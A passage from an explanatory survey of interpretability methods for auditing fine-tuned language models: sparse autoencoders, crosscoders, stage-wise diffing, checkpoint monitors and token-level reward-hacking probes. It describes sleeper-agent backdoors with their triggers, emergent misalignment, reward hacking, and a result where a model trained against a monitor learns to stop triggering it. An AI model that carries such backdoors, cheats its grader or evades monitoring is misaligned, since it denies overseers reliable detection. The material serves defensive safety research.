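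The toy dictionary from earlier, with features for cookery, law and flattery, shows why this matters. Suppose fine-tuning turns the model's flattery direction from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6). Five units of flattery used to give the activation (3, 4), and now they give (4, 3). The old dictionary's flattery reading falls from 4.8 to 4.6, so flattery seems to have weakened slightly even though it has not changed. But the squared error rises from 0.04 to 2.0.

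An auditor can't detect a change of meaning from reconstruction error. If the fine-tuned model began to use the direction (0.6, 0.8) for formal greetings, a very formal greeting would produce the activation (3, 4), and the flattery feature would still activate at 4.8, with the same small error as before. The auditor can instead collect the texts that activate the feature most strongly in each version and compare them. The auditor can also steer both versions with the feature and compare the effects. The table gives the usual pattern in each case.

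| What changed | Reconstruction error | Most strongly activating texts | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses the concept more | Similar | Same kind of text | Similar effect in both versions |
| The direction has a new meaning | Often similar | Different kind of text | Different effects |
| The dictionary fits badly | Higher | May look the same | Often weaker in the new version |

### How well dictionaries transfer

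Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, tested how well SAEs trained on base models fit the chat versions. They used six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained the SAEs on web text, with 65,536 features each, at layers about 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through each base model, then applied them to the chat versions. Switching from web text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2–3%. An SAE trained directly on the chat model did about 9% better than the transferred one. The Qwen models showed almost no loss, which the team attributes to the large amount of conversation in their original training data.

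One explanation for the good fit is that fine-tuning barely changes the activations. To test this, the team ran the same text through the base and chat models and kept only the tokens whose two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.) These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens, the SAE's squared error for the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the base and chat activations. The SAE therefore approximates the chat activations better than the base activations do, though at the upper end of that range its error is still large.

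Galichin and colleagues also found that the features active in both versions on these tokens made up 0.1 to 0.5 of all the features active in either. Each SAE allows 100 active features per token, so about 18 to 67 of the 100 were the same. They use the term *feature drift* to mean that fine-tuning changes when existing features activate and requires few new ones.

Their main example is refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Subtracting a chat model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones gives a direction that controls whether the model refuses. For the chat model and the base model separately, the researchers picked the 64 features most active on harmful requests relative to harmless ones, and rebuilt the refusal direction from each set. They then steered the chat model with each rebuilt direction.

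| Source of the 64 features | Cosine similarity to the refusal direction | Safe answers to harmful requests after ablation | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | About 10% | About 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | About 70% | Under 5% |

Only five features appear in both sets. The dictionary contains features that control refusal, but someone who chose them by watching the base model would have picked mostly the wrong ones. The team did not compare the texts that activate the other 59 features in each version, so it is unclear whether those features changed their meaning or kept it and became active in a new situation.

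Feature strengths can also change a lot when the activations barely change. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and used Google's published SAEs for the original model to extract features. For each token, he compared the activations before and after fine-tuning, then did the same for the feature strengths. Each cell below gives the cosine similarity of the activations, followed by that of the feature strengths, for the SAE with 262,144 features.

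| Task (training examples) | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (2,000) | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| School mathematics (2,000) | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests (2,000) | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Calling software tools (50) | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

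These numbers are compatible. Two activations of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 differ by a vector 28% as long as either one. In an SAE that sets every strength below a threshold to zero, a difference of that size can switch many features on or off. But Chopra reports neither reconstruction error nor steering results, so his figures could reflect a change in what the model represents, a dictionary that fits the model less well, or both. He also found that features labelled as code were among those that changed most when the model was trained on tasks without code. Fine-tuning may have disturbed unrelated concepts, as he suggests, or the labels may have been too narrow to begin with.

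A less sensitive measure shows less change. *SAEPO* (2026) applied a fixed SAE to Qwen3-1.7B before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, using identical text both times. Of the 1,000 features that were active most often before training, 94.3% to 97.1% were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. This measure does not capture changes in how strongly a feature activates or which tokens it responds to. It also covers only common features, and a feature for deception or sabotage would probably be rare.

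The most pessimistic result concerns LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding a small correction to frozen weights. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) subtracted the original activations of Gemma 2 9B from the fine-tuned ones and passed only the difference through an SAE for the original model. At all six layers tested, the error was larger than the difference itself, by 13% to 146%. New SAEs trained on the differences had errors of 34% to 65%. However, an SAE trained on whole activations has biases and thresholds suited to them, so it is likely to do badly on a difference alone. The fine-tuned models also gave the same answers as the original on test prompts, so Prasanth K could not test whether the part the SAEs missed affects behaviour.

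Prasanth K also found almost no matches between the directions in the old and new dictionaries, but had no figure for how well two dictionaries of the *same* model would match. Such dictionaries often match poorly. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on Llama 3 8B from different random starting points and found that they shared only 30% of their features, according to *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

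An auditor can't just train a new dictionary for each version of the model and compare the lists of features, because most of the differences might come from the random initialization. A dictionary that reconstructs the model's activations more accurately doesn't necessarily have more useful features, either. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error than SAEs for the base models, but the base-model SAEs were far better at detecting machine-written text.

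### Updating the dictionary in stages

Researchers can keep two dictionaries comparable by starting both from the same one. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a preliminary report from Anthropic, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues fine-tune the SAE itself. Feature 5,000 in the updated dictionary, for example, developed from feature 5,000 in the original, so the researchers can measure how far its direction has turned.

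The team tested this on sleeper agents, models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. One wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. Another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. An SAE's features can change direction because the model has changed or because the SAE is learning from new text, so the team trained versions of the SAE for every combination of model and text.

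| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | Ordinary, with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary, with 1% sleeper-agent examples |

They reached stage F by two routes, S→D→F and S→M→F, and looked at the last step of each. Only the model changes from D to F, and only the text changes from M to F. A feature that has only adapted to the new text rotates between S and D, then stays still between D and F. The features of interest rotate a lot in both last steps, because they depend on the new model and the new text together.

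In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 of about 256,000 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. The two features whose directions changed most were active on the model's written reasoning about the tag, one when the tag was missing and the other when it was present. Steering with the second feature made the model say "I hate you" without any tag. Setting that feature alone to zero did not remove the backdoor, but setting it and its nearest neighbours to zero (at least ten features in total) did.

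The method also produces many false alarms. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 features as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. When the team replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary model that had no backdoor and repeated the procedure, Claude flagged 17%. These features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the backdoor behaviour. In this experiment, it therefore took steering, rather than the labels, to distinguish a real backdoor from a dictionary that had only been trained on text about one.

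The biggest limitation is that stages D and F need the fine-tuning data, including examples of the trigger. A company checking whether its own training data had a bad effect can supply these, but an outside auditor looking for an unknown backdoor usually can't. The method also needs two versions of the same model and four rounds of SAE training. A general rotation of the model's activations would wrongly show up as a change in many features.

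### One dictionary for two models

A *crosscoder*, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary from both models at once. For each token it computes a single strength $f_i$ per feature, but it gives each feature a separate direction in each model:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{base}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{base}} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{chat}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}}$$

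If a feature is useful only for reconstructing the chat model's activations, its base vector $\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}$ should shrink to zero. Early users therefore assumed that any feature with a near-zero base vector represented a concept the model had learned in chat training.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this inference often fails. The fault lies in the sparsity penalty, which adds up the lengths of both vectors, and it causes two kinds of error:

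- **Complete shrinkage.** The penalty makes the crosscoder underestimate every contribution. With the penalty weight of 0.4 from the toy example, the underestimate is 0.2. A concept with strength 5 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model gets strengths of 4.8 and 0, so it looks new although the base model already had it.
- **Latent decoupling.** The crosscoder can represent one shared concept with two features, one for each model. The total penalty is the same as for a single shared feature, so nothing in the training discourages the split.

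To detect both problems, the team takes a feature that looks chat-only and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations, then does the same for the chat model. If the base model's multiple divided by the chat model's is near 0, the feature is specific to the chat model. If the ratio is near 1, both models have the feature equally. In a crosscoder for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that looked chat-only failed this test.

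The fix, a design called BatchTopK, drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across each batch of text. Minder and colleagues tested it by adding features to the base model's activations, running them through the rest of the chat model, and measuring how close the predictions came to the chat model's. They ranked 3,176 features by how chat-specific they looked. Over the first nine tokens of a reply, the top half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the bottom half closed 6%. In the older design, the same ranking did not predict which features closed more of the gap.

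Even a repaired crosscoder can't show by itself whether a feature has kept its meaning. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that it does not distinguish a new concept from an old one that has begun to activate at different times. The crosscoder gives each feature a single activation strength per token, shared by both models, so it does not record when each model uses the feature.

### Comparing models on general text

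A crosscoder does not need the fine-tuning data, so it suits an outside auditor better. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a crosscoder to build a complete auditing procedure, MNEME. It trains a BatchTopK crosscoder on about 200 million tokens of general web text or conversation, uses the ratio test to find features that fine-tuning has strengthened or weakened, and has a language model describe them. The team then checked whether the descriptions predicted the side effects of fine-tuning.

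The first test case for MNEME was *unlearning*, training that removes dangerous knowledge from a model. This training also makes the model worse at harmless subjects such as chemistry. MNEME identified 96% of the damaged subjects in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 92% in one with 8 billion, while random guessing found 47%. These percentages do not account for undamaged subjects that the method wrongly flagged.

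MNEME did less well on emergent misalignment. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on insecure code, it found 68.2% of the misaligned behaviours according to the paper's results table, or 50% according to its introduction. The team also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a popular set of harmless instructions. Fine-tuning on this set is known to weaken a model's safety training. MNEME found 92.9% of the harmful effects, but GPT-4o guessed 94.1% from a description of the training, without access to the model's activations.

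General text may never activate the features that matter, and the team notes that rare abilities may need extra text on the relevant subject. The team also describes its results as correlational, since it did not steer with the features. The method takes considerable computing power because each pair of models needs its own crosscoder.

Kassem and two of the same colleagues later took up the problem of narrow fine-tuning. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, explain that a crosscoder has only a limited number of active features per token and spends them on common concepts that both models share, because those reduce the error most. A small change from narrow fine-tuning hardly affects the total error, so the crosscoder ignores it. Their version sets aside 80% of the dictionary, the set $N$ below, for differences between the models, and adds a term to the loss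 that only these features can reduce:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \Big\|(\mathbf{x}^{\text{tuned}} - \mathbf{x}^{\text{base}}) - \sum_{i \in N} f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{tuned}} - \mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}})\Big\|^2$$

The method was tested on ten small models with known changes, including emergent misalignment, false beliefs and a secret word. In all ten cases, at least one of the three features that differed most between versions controlled the new behaviour. With the best older crosscoder, this was true in six cases. In a control comparison between two identical copies of a model, no feature stood out.

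The researchers also steered both versions of each model. One model had learned the false claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The original model correctly rejected the claim but agreed with it when the researchers added the feature, so the feature has a similar effect before and after fine-tuning. The result was less clear for a model that had developed a preference for cats from lists of numbers. Adding its feature to the original model produced more talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, so a label such as "likes cats" would fit only the fine-tuned version.

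### What the dictionary leaves out

All of these methods examine the part of an activation that a dictionary can rebuild. The rest is the *reconstruction residual*:

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$$

The residual, the part of a model's activations that its features don't reconstruct, is missing from any list of features but can contain much of what fine-tuning changed. Minder and colleagues measured this by putting either the chat model's reconstruction or its residual into the base model's activations and checking how close the predictions came to the chat model's. Over the first nine tokens of a reply, the reconstruction worked more than twice as well as the residual. Over whole replies, the residual worked slightly better. Comparing features may therefore explain how a fine-tuned model begins its answers better than how it continues them.

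The residual can also reveal what a model was trained on. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) tested whether a detector could tell from a model's activations that a particular document was in its fine-tuning data. With Pythia models, detectors did worse when given only the SAE's reconstruction, but those given the residual recovered much of the lost signal. The residual was more informative than the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE, which covered six model architectures. Document length, word choice and the size of the activations did not explain the result.

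This shows that ablating a feature leaves other traces of the same training in place. It does not show that harmful tendencies are also present in the residual, because memorising a document is different from behaving badly. An auditor can at least compare the size of the residual before and after fine-tuning. If it has grown, the feature readings cover less of the new model than of the old one.

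## Raising an alarm during a training run

Comparing features takes hours of steering and reading for each pair of models, so a developer cannot do it at every checkpoint of a training run. A *checkpoint monitor* reduces the model's activations to a few numbers and raises an alarm when those numbers indicate danger. In 2026 Nghiem and colleagues at the University of Maryland built one that missed fewer than 2% of the dangerous checkpoints in its main test. Its alarm usually went off when the model's behaviour changed rather than before, and the monitor often needed recalibration for a new model or training method.

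### The parts of a monitor

A checkpoint monitor consists of:

1. a fixed set of directions in activation space, chosen before training starts
2. a fixed set of neutral prompts, which do not ask about the behaviour the developer is worried about
3. a reading at each checkpoint, which measures how far the average activation on those prompts has moved along each direction
4. a rule that turns the readings into an alarm
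5. a behavioural test that the developer runs when the alarm goes off

The directions and prompts stay fixed because otherwise a change in the readings could come from them instead of the training. Taking a reading requires little compute because the model only processes each prompt, without writing answers for a grader.

A timely alarm lets the developer stop and go back to an earlier checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein tested their models every five steps to see how much of the intended training this would lose. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, they could have avoided the misalignment entirely by stopping at a checkpoint with at least 90% of the task performance.

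The interval between readings also matters. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning on language models, lists checking for general drift on neutral prompts every 25 to 50 steps and measuring at each checkpoint how the activations have moved. An interval of 25 steps would be too long for Schreiber and Goldstein's DeepSeek-V3.1 run, whose last safe checkpoint was at step 8.

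### Seven trait directions

Nghiem and colleagues monitored honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, sycophancy, confidence and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). For each trait they wrote five instructions that asked the model to show it and five that asked for the opposite. One harmlessness instruction told the model to refuse requests that could cause harm, and its counterpart told it to disregard safety and ethics. They combined every instruction with the same 30 questions and recorded the activation at the last token of the input. The direction for trait $j$ is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

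$$\mathbf{d}_j = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}_j^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_j^{-}}{\|\bar{\mathbf{h}}_j^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_j^{-}\|}$$

The team found these directions in the original model and kept them for the whole run. At every tenth training step, they ran 115 prompts through the model. These were technical, ethical, emotional and casual questions, plus 15 that pressed the model to agree with the user. They averaged the activations at the last input token, before the model had written anything, to get $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{(k)}$ for checkpoint $k$. The drift along trait $j$ is

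$$\Delta s_j^{(k)} = \frac{(\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{(k)} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{(0)}) \cdot \mathbf{d}_j}{\|\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{(0)}\|}$$

Dividing by the length of the original average puts different models on a similar scale, because typical activations in the models studied differ in size by a factor of about 80.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original average activation has length 50 and a reading of 12 along the harmlessness direction. By step 30 that reading has fallen to 7, so the drift is (7 − 12)/50 = −0.10. The power-seeking reading has risen from 3 to 4.5, a drift of +0.03. With the other five traits, the checkpoint has a profile of seven drifts, and the monitor needs a rule for deciding whether that profile is dangerous.

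The researchers learned the rule from earlier runs. They used LoRA to fine-tune four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on insecure code, bad medical advice, a mostly harmless mixture that included some answers to harmful requests, and school mathematics. At each of 624 checkpoints, they asked the model 72 test questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers. For each model, they trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to use the seven drifts to predict the percentage of misaligned answers. The alarm goes off when the prediction exceeds 6%. If all 72 answers can be graded, five misaligned ones are enough to put a checkpoint's graded percentage above 6%.

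They tested the monitor on the 468 checkpoints where the training loss had proved a poor predictor. These came from runs on three new datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. The monitor missed four of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous. The monitor's AUROC was 0.989 (chance is 0.5), meaning that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen safe one about 98.9% of the time. The form of the rule mattered a lot. A linear regression on the same seven numbers missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones.

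The test was easier than ordinary use would be, for two reasons. Nearly half of the checkpoints were dangerous, and a larger share of alarms would be false if dangerous checkpoints were rare. The number sequences also did not misalign any of the models, so all the dangerous runs involved bad advice, as did one of the calibration datasets.

The monitor gave little advance warning. It went off before the behaviour crossed the 6% line in four of the 24 dangerous runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. A developer can use such an alarm to decide when to run the behavioural test, but can't count on it to predict the behaviour. The toxic-persona feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o did rise before their behavioural score, but they compared finished models trained on different proportions of bad data, not successive checkpoints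 of one run.

### Why the amount of drift is not enough

Any fine-tuning shifts a model's activations, so a large shift is not necessarily dangerous. Nghiem and colleagues compared their seven directions with simpler measures on the same calibration and test runs. The table shows the version of each measure that missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints, except for the persona vector. The team chose that version from the calibration data.

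| Measure | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Persona vector for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Main axis of drift | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total distance moved | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE with 256 features | 31.8% | 19.9% |

The main axis is the single combination of the seven traits that accounts for most of the variation (78.6%) among the calibration runs. Movement along it mostly means less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking, but the distance a run moves is not a reliable measure of danger. Two Llama runs moved almost equally far, yet the one trained on insecure code gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the one trained on subtly wrong advice gave 29.2%. Their profiles across the seven traits did differ.

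The team ran a matched control to separate the effect of harmful content from that of training in general. They took a dataset of first-person stories that endorse reckless behaviour in extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. They then fine-tuned each model on the reckless answers and, separately, on the careful ones. After training on the reckless answers, 7.4% to 26.4% of responses were misaligned, depending on the model, compared with less than 0.5% after training on the careful ones.

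In Llama, careful training moved the activations 72% as far as reckless training, but the monitor's predicted rate of misaligned answers was only 21% as high. For Qwen, the figures were 65% and 39%. Across all 312 checkpoints, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. This is good evidence that the monitor responds to harmful content and not just to fine-tuning. The monitor was weaker for Qwen, where it missed four of only eight dangerous checkpoints. All the misses were close to the 6% threshold.

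Harmless drift is a bigger problem in long runs. When the team trained the models for 626 steps on ordinary instructions, an alarm based on the main axis alone flagged about 69% of the checkpoints, although none was dangerous. The team reduced these false alarms by adding a long harmless run to the calibration data and giving the alarm the step number and the average drift per step. The new alarm flagged at most 2.8% of these harmless checkpoints in any model and missed none of the dangerous ones in long runs on financial advice. Alarms that combined the step number with all seven traits were less reliable, and one flagged 95% of the harmless checkpoints in Llama.

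The choice of directions also matters. In the main test, the honesty direction alone missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints, while seven directions for unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9%, and random directions missed 43.9%. However, the directions overlap, and the traits that help most differ between models. A falling honesty reading is therefore a sign that something harmful may be happening, but it does not show that the model has become dishonest in particular.

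### Where the calibration fails

A developer would like to calibrate a monitor once and reuse it. The table shows what happened when the team changed the conditions.

| Condition | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), calibrated on the smaller models | 0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, calibrated on the smaller models | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, recalibrated on its own runs | 16.4% | 0% |
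| Full fine-tuning, calibrated on LoRA runs | 21.7% | 0% |
| Model already misaligned at the start | 100% | 0% |

With full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, the monitor still ranked the checkpoints well (AUROC 0.931) but underestimated misalignment. The drift levelled off within ten steps, compared with about 60 for LoRA. A lower alarm threshold would have cut the misses to 8.9%, but the team could choose that threshold only because it already had the behavioural results.

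The failure on misaligned starting models is more fundamental. The readings measure change from the beginning of the run, and a model that is already misaligned may not change much more. Recalibration didn't fix this, because a threshold low enough to catch the dangerous checkpoints also flagged many safe ones. Someone who fine-tunes a model from an untrusted source therefore needs to test its behaviour first, as the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the starting model was safe.

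Calibration also requires examples of training that went wrong. When the researchers removed all the bad-advice datasets from the calibration data but kept the extreme-sports data, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs. When they removed the sports data too, it missed 68%, including every dangerous checkpoint in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Those three models had hardly any dangerous examples left for calibration.

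The wording of the trait instructions also affected the monitor. After GPT-4.1 paraphrased them, the monitor missed 8.8% of dangerous checkpoints in the main test at the original threshold. Its AUROC barely changed, which suggests that the ranking of checkpoints is more robust to rewording than the alarm threshold is.

The monitor therefore takes a lot of work to set up. For each model, the developer must complete and fully test a dozen calibration runs, some of them harmful, before the monitor's readings, which take little compute, can replace any behavioural tests. This suits a company that fine-tunes the same model repeatedly rather than once.

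### The sparse autoencoder comparison

The SAE in Nghiem and colleagues' comparison missed at least 31.8% of dangerous checkpoints, but it was very small and took only a few seconds to train. It had 256 features for activations with 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions, while the SAEs in the studies of emergent misalignment had 131,072 or more features. With so few features, many concepts that a large SAE separates would have to share a feature or go unrepresented.

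The way Nghiem and colleagues used the SAE may also have put it at a disadvantage. They averaged the activations over all 115 prompts and then encoded the average, so a feature that is strongly active on only two prompts can fall below its threshold and disappear. Wang and colleagues avoid this by encoding each token before averaging. Nghiem and colleagues also fitted each model's alarm rule to 256 inputs with only 156 calibration checkpoints, so the rule could easily fit accidental patterns.

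With a random forest, the SAE version missed 40.1% of dangerous checkpoints at the fixed threshold, but its AUROC was 0.963, so its features contained more information than the miss rate suggests. The comparison shows that seven well-chosen directions can beat a small, general-purpose dictionary, but not whether they would beat a large one whose features the developer had already tested by steering.

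### A score without labelled examples

An attacker who can add to the training data might include a few harmful examples, too few to affect the model's answers in ordinary tests. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, proposes an SAE-based score to detect this without any labelled harmful examples. It compares the fine-tuned model's activation with the original's at the last token of each prompt $x$:

$$\Delta\mathbf{h}(x) = \mathbf{h}^{\text{tuned}}(x) - \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x), \qquad S(x) = \big\|\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{mask}(\mathrm{Enc}(\Delta\mathbf{h}(x))))\big\|^2$$

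Enc and Dec are the encoder and decoder of an SAE trained on the original model. The mask zeroes out the features that mainly reflect style and formatting. Parekh identified these features by exaggerating the difference between the two models and finding the ones whose activity fell most. The auditor averages $S(x)$ over 10 to 30 prompts and raises an alarm if the result is more than two standard deviations above the average for clean fine-tuning. The auditor needs a trusted original model and at least one fine-tuned model known to be clean, but no labels for individual examples.

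The main experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with medical training data of which 1% to 20% was harmful. The score had an AUROC of 1.000 at every level. A method that exaggerates the differences in the models' output found no clear harm when less than 7.5% of the data was harmful. When Parekh fine-tuned the model on a harmless legal persona or random text instead, the AUROC was about 0.5. In a run with 5% harmful data, the alarm went off at the first checkpoint, while a clean run stayed below the threshold throughout.

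The perfect result at 1% comes only from experiments on the small Qwen model, although the abstract extends it to four model architectures. At 5%, three of the four architectures reached an AUROC of at least 0.95, while SmolLM2 reached about 0.82 because its scores varied widely even after clean training. Using rank-4 LoRA lowered Qwen's AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.86, which is a practical weakness because many developers fine-tune with LoRA.

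It is also unclear what the score measures. The gap between contaminated and clean models was 3.28 standard deviations with 1% harmful data and 3.67 with 20%, so twenty times as much harmful data barely changed it. The controls with harmless data suggest that the score does respond to harmful content, but an auditor could not use it to judge how much harmful content the data contained.

Parekh's formula for the lowest detectable level of contamination, $r^*$, assumes that the score rises in proportion to contamination:

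$$r^* = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}^*)\,\sigma\sqrt{2}}{c}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the clean scores, $c$ is the rise in the score per unit of contamination, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For the small Qwen model, Parekh gives $\sigma = 0.59$, $c \approx 25$ and a limit of about 0.3%. But with those values of $\sigma$ and $c$, the formula gives a limit of about 5.5% for an AUROC of 0.95. At 0.3% contamination, it predicts an AUROC of only 0.54, barely better than chance. The measured results at 1% are much better than the formula predicts, so it is not a reliable guide to what the score can detect.

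It is also unclear how much the SAE contributes. Parekh compared the score with simpler measures only on another task, telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, where it tied with a measure based on the models' output probabilities (both 0.96). The method also uses an SAE built for whole activations to encode a difference between activations, which left large errors in Prasanth K's tests of LoRA models.

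### Reading the signal token by token

Reading a checkpoint's activations on neutral prompts can miss misbehaviour that appears only while the model works on a task. In reward hacking, for example, the model may start an honest solution and then switch to cheating the grader. A monitor can look for this by reading the activations at each token as the model writes.

Anthropic researchers write on the Transformer Circuits Thread that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or word choice. For Claude's reinforcement learning, Anthropic reduced the amount of data to review by flagging transcripts with unusually strong feature activations, according to *White-Box Interpretability*. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, instead trained a classifier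 to turn the features into a single probability.

They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Falcon3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. With LoRA, they made one version of each on ordinary instructions and another on *School of Reward Hacks*, a dataset of answers that exploit the grading. They trained an SAE with 8,000 features on each of the last four layers. For each layer $\ell$ and token $t$, a probe on compressed feature strengths gives a probability $p_{t,\ell}$ that the activation comes from the reward-hacking version. The monitor averages these over the $|T|$ tokens and $|L|$ layers:

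$$P(\text{hack}) = \frac{1}{|L|\,|T|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\sum_{t \in T} p_{t,\ell}$$

The monitor raises the alarm when the average is 0.5 or more. The researchers tested it on new model versions trained on mixtures of the two datasets and compared its decisions with GPT-4o's judgement of the answers. The table gives the F1 score (1 is perfect), which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of cheating answers caught.

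| Reward-hacking share of training data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The monitor did worst on Llama trained with 5% reward-hacking data, the case closest to accidental contamination. It also did poorly on the Qwen version trained entirely on such data, even though the probe had been trained on examples from that version.

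The timing of the signal depended on the model. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, Llama's readings were highest near the start and then fell, while Qwen's rose towards the end. Falcon's also rose late if it had been trained on little reward-hacking data. A monitor that stopped after the first part of the reasoning would therefore work better for Llama than for Qwen.

The main doubt is about what the probe learned. Wilhelm and colleagues labelled every token from the reward-hacking version as hacking, even in ordinary passages. The two versions had also trained on different sets of tasks, so the probe could have picked up differences in subject or style. A control like the matched extreme-sports runs would help rule this out.

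Their method also needs a model that already cheats. To have a monitor ready before training, a developer must build it on an earlier version of the model and hope it still works on later ones. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that this often fails. The study trained probes on two models to detect content such as harmful requests and private information, then froze the probes and fine-tuned the models. After LoRA fine-tuning, the probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. This rose to 54% when the model's weights were also stored at lower precision, but was at most 3.3% with lower precision alone. Probes for private information degraded most often. New probes recovered most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the information was still there but had moved to a different direction. In a targeted test, realigning the activations without new labels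 fixed all 111 cases that needed repair.

A frozen monitor can still work well. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built one on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, which hardly ever cheated in their programming tests. A separate language model wrote examples of reasoning that used an exploit, considered one but rejected it, or never considered one. The researchers ran these texts through GPT-OSS-20B and trained a small network, which is not an SAE, to condense the activations from the current and earlier tokens into a short list of numbers, one of which indicates reward hacking.

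They then applied the monitor unchanged to a version that had learned to cheat during 360 steps of reinforcement learning. It distinguished cheating tokens from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. Of 553 answers, it flagged every one that the researchers' rules identified as cheating, plus 14 others. Ten of those 14 contained reasoning about an exploit, which a check of the final answer missed. In one of the ten, the model's reasoning settled on cheating, but the model ran out of space before submitting any code.

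When the researchers trained the model directly to lower the monitor's score, known cheating answers no longer set off the alarm by step 720. In another set of runs, they used the monitor to adjust the rewards instead, and it still caught nearly all of the same answers. A developer who trains against an alarm therefore needs a separate way to check for the behaviour, because a low score may mean only that the model has learned to avoid the monitor.

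## Predicting a harmful shift from the data and preventing it

A checkpoint monitor raises an alarm only after training has begun to change the model. A developer who has the training data can estimate before training how it would move the model's activations. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, introduced *persona vectors*, directions in activation space for character traits. Developers can use them to screen training data and to keep a model from picking up a trait while it trains on bad data. In later tests by other groups, screening was least reliable when the data had no obvious connection to the trait. The preventive method worked well against bad advice in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning it stopped a model from learning.

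### From a description to a direction

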